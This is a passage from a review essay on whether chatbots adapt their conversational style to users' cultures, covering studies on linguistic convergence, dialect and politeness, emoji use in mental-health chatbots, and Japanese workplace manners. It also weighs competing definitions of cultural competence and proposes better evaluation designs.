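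An earlier experiment suggests that models other than ChatGPT also converge strongly. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 versions of Gemma and Llama take over one speaker's part in everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews, all in English. The models' replies were significantly closer in length to the previous turn than the original human replies were in 62.5% of comparisons, and they reused significantly more of that turn's words in 79.2%. Models trained to follow instructions generally converged less than those without that training.

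In all the studies, chatbots adapt their wording more than their users do. Only Chang and Wang compare users by country, and their evidence is the weakest.

### Matching words and meeting expectations

A chatbot can match a user's words closely and still get the manner wrong, because many relationships call for a different style from each person. A customer in a Japanese shop may use plain verb forms while the shop assistant replies in honorifics. A chatbot in the shop assistant's role that copied the plain forms would match the customer's style more closely but might well offend the customer. In a Persian exchange, the polite answer to an insistent offer may be a refusal, regardless of the proportion of pronouns in the reply.

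A user's style may also reflect a need that copying it would not meet. Someone who asks a hedged, nervous question about a medical result may want a plain answer. A tentative student may miss a correction that is just as tentative, as many readers did with the false statements about science.

Chatbots match users' language selectively. They can over-adapt to ordinary function words yet answer many dialect speakers in standard English. Kou and colleagues wrote 287 requests in several varieties of English, keeping the content the same, and measured how much of the difference between varieties carried over into the replies. Five deployed chatbots reproduced 9% to 21% of the difference for British spelling but at most 1% for African American English. Nigerian Pidgin was an exception, at 12% to 50%.

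Using more of a user's dialect doesn't necessarily make a chatbot's replies better. When Kou and colleagues trained a small model on a large number of examples that rewarded replies in dialect, its replies to Singlish speakers contained between 1.07 and 9.47 times as many of the trained dialect features as the users' own messages, depending on the training run. It also began using dialect with people who had written in standard English. A Singaporean might find the exaggerated Singlish mocking and dialect in reply to standard English baffling. The researchers then rewarded replies for matching the user's own density of dialect, and detected no increase in dialect in replies to standard-English users. They leave it to a variety's speakers to decide whether a model should use it at all, since word counts cannot settle that.

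### Comparing users in different countries

A YouGov survey from June and July 2025 asked more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries how polite they are to AI. KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds* reports that 43% of all users regularly say "please" or "thank you". This does not measure how polite users want AI to be, and a Dane who rarely says either may still like a polite answer. Danish and Swedish have no everyday word that works quite like "please", so part of their speakers' low ranking may reflect vocabulary.

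The results also depend on the measure used. Zhou and colleagues found polite wording in a much smaller share of people's messages, but a person can thank a chatbot regularly without doing so in every message.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots in mental Health*, showed 394 people in the United States and 401 in China a transcript in which someone discusses anxiety or depression with ChatGPT, then compared their reactions. The transcripts varied in whether ChatGPT used emojis or plain text, whether the person shared feelings or asked practical questions, and whether the exchange lasted one turn or several.

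*Mental health chatbots face a cultural divide over emoji use* (Petrova, 2026) reports that emojis lowered American participants' ratings of information quality. When the person in the transcript was sharing feelings, emojis also made Americans less willing to use such a service. A longer exchange raised the Americans' ratings on every measure. Chinese participants gave the chatbot the most favourable ratings throughout, and none of the three changes made a difference to them.

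Chinese users may care less about these details, but many of their answers were already at the top of the scale, which makes a small preference hard to detect. The Chinese transcripts were translated from the English ones because ChatGPT's own Chinese answers were longer and more detailed. This kept the content equal, but Chinese participants did not judge the style they would normally get. All participants read another person's conversation, which may feel different from receiving an emoji after describing one's own depression.

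### A friendly guide and a direct one

Most experiments on chatbot style use a single population, so they can show that style matters but not whether it matters differently elsewhere. For *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) recruited 470 people in the United States whose first language was English. Participants imagined arriving in a foreign capital without their phone or documents and had eight minutes to find their embassy on a map. A friendly chatbot helped 155 of them, a direct one helped 157, and the other 158 followed written instructions instead. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and gave the same route step by step.

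| | Direct chatbot | Friendly chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the conversation (19 to 133) | 95.9 | 101.9 |
| Found the embassy | 62% | 76% |

The difference in satisfaction is small to moderate, at 0.36 standard deviations. The difference in success is 14 percentage points, with a plausible range from 4 to 24. People with a written list of steps did better at finding the embassy than people who had a conversation, even a pleasant one. This may apply only to simple tasks in which the whole map is visible.

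Tone may not have caused the higher success rate. The friendly chatbot also repeated instructions when someone seemed confused and occasionally mentioned nearby landmarks. Repetition could help a lost person even if the chatbot were curt. A cleaner test would have the direct chatbot repeat instructions just as often.

Participants' ratings of the chatbots were a poor guide to how well participants did the task. Those with the friendly chatbot succeeded more often but did not rate it significantly more helpful for the task. Success also didn't significantly predict satisfaction, and frequent users of chatbots were more satisfied but less likely to find the embassy. This may be partly because participants were never told whether they had picked the right building. Real users who accept a wrong answer often don't learn that it was wrong either, so a company that adjusts its chatbot's style using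 ratings alone could make it more pleasant without making it more useful.

Participants barely adapted their own style. They did not write longer messages to the friendly chatbot, although it wrote more, and their overall style was no closer to that of the chatbot they had used. Their language did correlate with the chatbot's in some categories, such as numbers and pronouns, but this may not reflect a change in style. A user who repeats the number after a guide says "go two blocks north" may just be checking the route.

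Derner and colleagues originally reported in their abstract that the friendly style improved task completion only among women, but in the revised paper they report no reliable difference between women and men. A significant effect in one group but not another doesn't establish that the groups differ, and the same caution applies to comparisons between countries.

### How Japanese workers rate a model's manners

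In *Evaluating the cultural alignment of multilingual LLMs in typical Japanese workplace scenarios*, Gao, Shimizu and colleagues (2026) had five models respond in Japanese to 30 workplace situations. In one, a junior employee notices a serious error in a senior colleague's report just as a meeting is ending. A suitable response would hint at the problem or raise it privately afterwards, rather than announce it in front of everyone, which would be wrong even with flawless honorifics.

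The raters came from a Japanese crowdsourcing site, and each had worked full-time in a Japanese company for at least a year. In 1,718 sessions, they read one response from each model, without knowing which model had written which, and scored each response from 1 to 5 on five statements. The last statement concerned overall fit with workplace culture.

The average scores for overall fit were 3.50 for Microsoft's Phi, 3.47 for GLM, 3.43 for LLM-jp, 3.39 for Qwen and 3.33 for Llama. Phi scored significantly higher than LLM-jp, the only one of the five developed in Japan. But the averages span only 0.17 points, and individual ratings typically varied by 0.8 to 0.9 points around their average, so a user would be unlikely to notice such differences in any one answer.

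In the situations about hierarchy, the raters scored polite language separately from social strategy, such as accepting a superior's advice humbly:

| Model | Polite language | Social strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Phi | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| GLM | 3.61 | 3.60 |
| LLM-jp | 3.71 | 3.47 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that LLM-jp had learned the forms of politeness better than when and why to use them. The table is consistent with that conclusion, and the pattern resembles the polite but misplaced answers to Persian offers. But LLM-jp also had the highest score on a different question about strategy, in situations that weigh achievement against care for colleagues, so its weakness isn't general. The raters also may not have separated the two qualities cleanly. The published reliability figures (0.91 to 0.95 for five statements) imply that answers to pairs of statements correlated at about 0.7 to 0.8 on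 average, which could happen if raters formed a general impression and marked every statement to match.

Four-fifths of the raters were over 40. Younger employees may have different ideas about how to correct a senior colleague, and the published averages cannot show whether they do. The models were also fairly small ones available in early 2025, and much stronger models have since come out.

### Whether people want human manners from a machine

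Gao and colleagues asked people to judge a model playing a junior employee, which is different from asking a chatbot to check a report. A manager who would resent hearing "the figure in row 12 is wrong" from a junior in a meeting may want that sentence from software, because no colleague gains or loses standing by it. The same manager may also want honorifics, since Japanese without them would sound odd from any speaker. Human norms could therefore apply to chatbots for some features of style but not for others.

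The evidence on how people treat chatbots is mixed. Blevins found that users adapt their function words to ChatGPT about as much as they would to a person, which supports an older theory that people apply social rules to computers without thinking. But Chen and colleagues cite a comparison of customer-service messages in which people were 14.5% less polite to AI assistants than to human staff. Both results concern what users write, so they don't show whether users who leave out polite phrases want the chatbot to leave them out too.

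The experiments on replies don't show whether people judge chatbots differently from humans, because none of them included a human speaker for comparison. Americans may dislike emojis in a chatbot's messages about depression because a machine sent them, or they may dislike them just as much from a human counsellor. The people looking for the embassy might have liked a friendly human guide more or less than they liked the friendly chatbot.

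An experiment could test whether people expect the same politeness from chatbots as from other people. Researchers would show the same replies to participants in several countries, telling half the participants in each country that a colleague wrote them and the other half that a chatbot did. Suppose Japanese raters accepted a blunt correction from the chatbot but not from the colleague, while Dutch raters accepted it from both. A benchmark based on how people in each country speak to each other would then favor chatbots that are more indirect in Japanese than their users want.

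## Does adapting style count as cultural competence?

Researchers often call a chatbot that handles cultural differences well "culturally competent", but they use the phrase for different abilities. Varadarajan and colleagues use it for inferring and adapting to the values a patient signals. They also call the follow rate "cultural sensitivity", a phrase other researchers use for respectful wording. Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues (2026) say in *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* that such loose terms can make a model look more capable than it is. For example, a school might adopt a chatbot because it did well on a quiz about customs, although pupils need it to do far more than recall facts.

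### Awareness, sensitivity and competence

Nejadgholi and colleagues propose three levels of ability, which they derive from three models of how people deal with other cultures:

- Milton Bennett (1986) described six stages. People first deny that cultures differ, then defend their own as superior, then play the differences down. Later they accept the differences, adapt to them, and finally make several perspectives part of their own identity.
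- Christopher Earley and Soon Ang (2003) divided "cultural intelligence" into motivation, knowledge, awareness of one's own thinking, and behaviour.
- Darla Deardorff (2006) described a cycle in which attitudes, knowledge and skills lead to inner changes such as empathy, and then to effective and appropriate communication.

The taxonomy excludes motivation, attitudes and empathy as purely human, and keeps whatever shows in text. It matches Bennett's stages to kinds of phrase. For example, "Our way is more advanced" signals defence, and "deep down, all cultures want the same things" signals playing differences down.

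| Level | Question about the model | Parts of the human models |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Does it know the customs? | Knowledge, from Earley and Ang and from Deardorff |
| Sensitivity | Does its first answer present differences respectfully? | Bennett's stages other than adaptation, and Deardorff's standard of appropriateness |
| Competence | Does it adapt as the conversation brings new information? | Bennett's adaptation, Earley and Ang's behaviour and awareness of one's own thinking, and Deardorff's skills and outward results |

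In the example illustrating the levels, a user from Japan asks for help apologising to an older colleague for a mistake at work. A model with awareness has learned that Japanese workplaces value formality. A model with sensitivity does not present this as a rule for every region, generation and company. A model with competence also revises its help when the user adds, for instance, that the colleague is an old friend who finds formal language cold.

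This user presumably already knows that Japanese offices are formal. Nejadgholi and colleagues acknowledge that models of human cultural competence come mostly from training for work, education and life abroad, and so describe culture from an outsider's point of view. Someone who wants help within their own culture may benefit much more from a well-worded draft than from the chatbot's facts about that culture.

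### No level for a good first reply

According to the taxonomy, competence means adapting over several turns, and only simulated multi-turn conversations or user studies can test it. Yet the taxonomy lists the benchmark from Havaldar and colleagues as a measure of competence and describes it as covering multi-turn exchanges. In that benchmark, the model picks only one reply to a fixed opening line, so it cannot test competence as the taxonomy defines it.

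The benchmark doesn't fit the other two levels well either. Sensitivity concerns how a model talks about cultural differences, but a neighbour who reports a damaged roof isn't talking about culture. Awareness is closer, because it includes knowledge of forms of address and similar conventions, and picking a reply from a list tests recognition. However, a model that writes a suitable first reply, as in the tests of Persian taarof, has also adapted its behaviour, without needing a second turn.

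Nejadgholi and colleagues say that the boundaries between levels aren't rigid, so this flaw can be fixed. The taxonomy could separate whether a reply's manner suits the situation from whether that manner changes when the user reveals something new.

### The case for counting style

In 1983 the linguist Jenny Thomas used the term "pragmatic failure" for the inability to understand "what is meant by what is said", and distinguished two kinds. In a pragmalinguistic failure, the wording has a different force from the one the speaker intended, as when an American takes a Japanese colleague's "It is possible" for a promise. In a sociopragmatic failure, the speaker misjudges what the situation calls for, as when a junior employee uses perfect honorifics but corrects a senior colleague in front of everyone.

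Thomas also observed that listeners make allowances for bad grammar but tend to take a fluent speaker's pragmatic failures for rudeness. Chatbots are fluent in widely used languages, so users have little reason to make allowances for them. On this view, a chatbot's unsuitable style counts as a failure of communication.

Models of human cultural competence support this view. The behavioural part of cultural intelligence includes tone, politeness strategies, pace and turn-taking, so a definition of competence that builds on it should include them. Deardorff's standard is that communication should be effective and appropriate, and style affects both. For example, many readers of gently worded corrections went on believing the false statement. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) cites research in which the quality of chatbot advice depended on its phrasing and tone as well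 as the recommendation itself.

In some rituals, speaking in a certain way is the act itself. When a guest ritually refuses food at first, for example, the host learns little about whether the guest is hungry, because the refusal is meant to show restraint and let the host insist. Apologies work similarly. If the user in Japan sends the older colleague a flippant message that contains all the right facts, the colleague may reasonably feel that the user hasn't apologized.

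This argument is also a problem for the criterion of stylistic sensitivity, because a ritual may have no content that stays the same when the style changes.

### The case that style is not enough

A chatbot can be polite and still give unsuitable advice. For example, it might address a patient fasting for Ramadan as respectfully and indirectly as the patient likes, but recommend taking a tablet with lunch. A test of tone would miss this problem. Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge that they reduce culturally aware communication to linguistic style, although it has many other dimensions.

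Fluent wording can also hide poor understanding. *CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2025) tested cultural reasoning with more than 30,000 scenarios from 145 countries. Models that judged 75% to 82% of scenarios correctly often gave fluent but culturally inappropriate explanations when asked to justify their answers.

#### Guessing the user's culture

A chatbot needs some idea of who the user is to adapt its style, but a name or nationality is weak evidence. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) point out in *Presumed Cultural Identity* that names can reach a chatbot through an introduction, a CV or stored memory, and that relying on them oversimplifies people's identities. For example, a woman called Yuki who grew up in Rotterdam might get deferential apologies that she finds baffling.

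However, results based on names may not hold for other cues. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six ways of signalling a user's social group across seven models and four writing and advice tasks. The cues had broadly similar effects, but responses varied enough to change some conclusions about bias.

A wrong guess about a user's identity would matter less if the user could easily correct it. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, gave models artificial conversations containing topics stereotypically associated with particular groups. The models inferred the user's group from these topics, and for several groups the inference persisted even when the user explicitly claimed a different identity. Adjusting the model's internal representation of the user towards the stated identity largely solved the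 problem, but ordinary users can't do this. The stereotypes were mostly American, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

#### Treating members of a culture as alike

Even a correct guess about someone's background can lead to a poor answer. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.1, predict people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Giving the models demographic profiles made most of them more accurate, but also moved their predictions towards each group's average. The most accurate models predicted answers that were far more alike within a group than the answers its members gave.

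The survey concerns values, but a test of style could also reward a model for treating everyone from a country as typical. This could happen if the accepted replies come from the country's average rating. A blunt Japanese user and a tactful Dutch user would then both get replies in a style they dislike.

#### What each side can answer

People who count style as part of competence can accept most of these objections. They don't have to claim that good manners make up for bad advice. The problem of guessing also isn't specific to style, since a chatbot that recommends halal restaurants because of a user's surname makes the same mistake with content. In both cases the chatbot relies on weak evidence about the user, and the user's own messages are usually better evidence than a name.

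A chatbot that keeps its default style also relies on a guess about the user, since even a plain fact in Japanese has to be stated at some level of politeness. Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, defend using culture as a first guess when a system knows nothing about a user, but argue that the system should replace that guess as it learns more.

Critics can reply that a starting guess is harmless only if the model gives it up, and the experiments with stated identities show that models sometimes don't. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, add that users often want personalised recommendations, but bias and personalisation are hard to tell apart in practice. A user who receives an unusually deferential answer normally can't see whether it reflects their own messages or their surname. *Reading Between the Prompts* therefore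 argues that chatbots should tell users when they infer an identity and let them control its use. This seems a reasonable condition for adapting style, although very frequent notices would annoy users.

### Learning an unfamiliar culture

Saha and colleagues question whether knowledge of particular cultures should be the goal. They extend a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller about an octopus that learns patterns in text without knowing what the words refer to. In their version, two pairs of friends, each split between two islands, send messages through an underwater cable. Each pair has its own shared past and way of talking. The octopus listens in, learns both ways of talking, then cuts the cable and answers one island's messages itself without anyone noticing.

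Then a new castaway asks to speak to a friend whose conversations the octopus has never heard. If the octopus answers in a style it knows, the newcomer finds the replies incoherent and may conclude that the shipwreck has affected the friend's mind. The octopus needs to notice that this pair is different, keep the conversation going, and learn the new pattern from a few messages.

Saha and colleagues call this ability meta-cultural competence. They argue that tests of known cultures can't measure it, and that no test can cover every culture, because a culture can be as narrow as dog lovers in Albuquerque. Its first component, variational awareness, is knowing that customs differ, even without knowing each one. The second, explication and negotiation, is making clear what the system doesn't know about the user's culture and finding it out efficiently. PragAlign does a little of this by asking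 the user for a missing fact before drafting a message.

Saha and colleagues suggest measuring variational awareness through entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p(d) log₂ p(d)

where p(d) is the probability that the model gives to answer d. H is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it considers two answers equally likely. About two-thirds of countries drive on the right, so for the question "Which side do people drive on?" H should be about 0.92. If the question names Kenya, H should fall to 0. The score Δ is the average fall in uncertainty when the question names a country:

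Δ = average of (H without a country − H with a country)

In a demonstration that tested the small model Llama 3.1 8B on 25 questions and five countries, naming the country reduced uncertainty for 48% of questions about the United States and India, 40% about China and Kenya, and 24% about Iran. These reductions had little to do with how many answers the model got right. Its accuracy was lowest for the United States (36%), the only country with a positive average Δ.

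The score suits questions about driving better than questions about manners. Suppose someone asks a model whether a guest should accept tea at once. It gives "yes" a probability of 90% when the question names no country and 50% when it names Iran. The model has moved in the right direction, but its uncertainty has risen from 0.47 to 1, so Δ is −0.53 and the change counts as a failure. People from the same country also disagree about manners, so a good model should often remain unsure even when the question names the country. Saha and colleagues note that they mostly discuss facts rather than norms. A more useful test for style would check whether the model asks a sensible question or changes its manner after a hint.

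### Style depends on context

In *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025), Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman draw on sociolinguistics to argue that culture is a process people take part in, rather than a collection of facts. They divide competence into adapting to a culture and judging when adaptation is welcome. For example, users may want a system to understand their dialect without writing in it.

Many datasets contain statements of the form "in this culture, people do this". Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman argue that researchers who collect such statements from online discussions mostly collect stereotypes. An American who asks for a "pop" instead of a "soda" may reveal a Midwestern background, but a written claim that Midwesterners say "pop" records a belief about them, which can persist after the habit has died out. Online discussions also omit habits that nobody thinks to mention.

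This is a good objection to prompts that tell a model that Japanese communication is often indirect. It is weaker against a model that learned honorifics from large amounts of ordinary Japanese writing, in which people use the forms rather than describe them.

The same style can also mean different things in different settings. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman cite a study of Asian American high-school students who sometimes imitated a foreign accent. This could be a way of accommodating immigrant parents, but among classmates it could be mockery. Exaggerated Singlish from a chatbot also risks coming across as mockery.

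Who is speaking matters too. In an AI-generated podcast about a scientific paper, one host mentions old films that "your grandma might watch". A human host could build rapport with this remark, but it doesn't work coming from a program that has no grandmother.

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman recommend localisation as a more modest aim. Developers would specify a system's users and task, then test whether it behaves suitably in that setting. A Korean in-car assistant that keeps to the speech level its maker chose is an example of localisation. For a health chatbot, it may be more useful to distinguish users by medical literacy than by nationality. A style test can directly support a claim about localisation, such as "this assistant addresses Korean drivers formally", without showing that the assistant understands Korean culture.

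### Thin and thick evaluation

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used the example of a wink to distinguish thin from thick description. A thin description covers only the closing of one eyelid, while a thick description includes what the movement meant, such as whether it was a conspiratorial signal to a friend, a parody or a rehearsal. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* that most cultural tests of AI are thin.

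In one study, 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka judged AI-generated pictures of their own cultures, first alone and then in workshops of about four hours. They considered more than factual accuracy, noticing when typical things were missing, when details came from the wrong region, when elements didn't belong together, and when a picture had unwelcome connotations. One participant objected to a picture of women wearing jewellery at a press club, because women go there to protest and these women looked as if they had come for a picnic.

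Participants also disagreed about what makes a good picture. One participant in Pakistan defended images of women in traditional clothes as typical of the country, while another wanted at least one of the four images to show a woman from a modern society. An average rating would have hidden this disagreement, but the discussion let participants explain and reconsider their views.

Qadri and colleagues studied pictures but left open how to apply their method to text. *JuICE* adapted their categories for written answers. Thick errors, which include failures of tone, made up 46.5% of the errors that people found, compared with 39.1% for the Gemini judge and 24.0% for the GPT judge. Thick evaluation can therefore cover style, but it challenges the assumption that a score from 1 to 5 captures it. Two drafts of an apology could get the same politeness score even though Japanese readers find one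 sincere and the other sarcastic.

The drawback is that nobody can hold a four-hour workshop for every new model in every country, and comments from different workshops are hard to turn into a ranking. Qadri and colleagues accept this and want to keep thin tests for things that are easy to verify. Some features of style are easy to verify. A rule that checks Korean verb endings, for example, is about as thin as a test can be, and it worked very well. But readers have to judge whether an apology sounds sincere.

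### Three imperfect models

The difference between these positions is clearer in a hypothetical version of the apology, where the user's mistake embarrassed an older colleague in front of a client and nobody else in the office knows about it.

- Model A drafts an apology in beautiful honorifics, then advises the user to read it aloud at the next team meeting, which would embarrass the colleague again.
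- Model B sensibly advises a private apology, but drafts it in blunt, plain Japanese.
- Model C gives good advice and a suitable formal draft. The user then explains that the colleague is an old friend who finds formal language cold, and Model C produces another formal draft.

| Position | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test of style in one reply | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Thomas's pragmatic failure | Sociopragmatic failure | Pragmalinguistic failure | Pragmalinguistic failure in the second draft |
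| Three-level taxonomy | Competence not yet tested | Competence not yet tested | Not competent |
| Meta-cultural competence | Depends on whether it can learn | Depends on whether it can learn | Fails to learn |
| Localisation | Unsuitable for this task | Unsuitable for this task | Suitable only where the usual formality fits |
| Thick evaluation | Readers may object to the public setting | Readers may hear no remorse | Readers may find the second draft distant |

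People holding any of these positions can agree that none of these models helped the user properly. The dispute over whether Model A is partly competent is mostly about what the word means. Model A lacks competence if that means everything a user needs, but if it means a set of skills, Model A has one of them and Model B has another. Thomas's terms are more useful here than either label because they can be used to identify what went wrong.

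A single score for the whole answer could rate Models A and B equally, although one needs better judgement and the other needs better Japanese. A test that stops after one reply can't distinguish Model C from a model that adjusts when the user corrects it. Researchers should therefore score style and advice separately and include at least one correction from the user.

Researchers also disagree about how a chatbot should behave before it has good evidence about the user. Suppose it knows only that the user is called Yuki. Saha and colleagues would allow a cultural starting guess, whereas *Reading Between the Prompts* opposes personalisation based only on stereotypes. Briefly asking who the message is for would satisfy both. If the user wants an answer at once, the developer has to choose between the two approaches, and no definition of competence can establish which one users prefer.

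Adapting style is best seen as one part of cultural competence, and a good score for a single reply shows only that the model's manner suits that situation. A small extension to the 48 conversations from Havaldar and colleagues could provide a stricter test. After the model's first reply, the user would object that it was too blunt or too vague, and raters would check whether the next reply changed in manner but kept the same advice. Half of the objections should go against the national pattern, for example a Dutch user asking for more tact, so that a model that merely follows the stereotype would fail half of the test.
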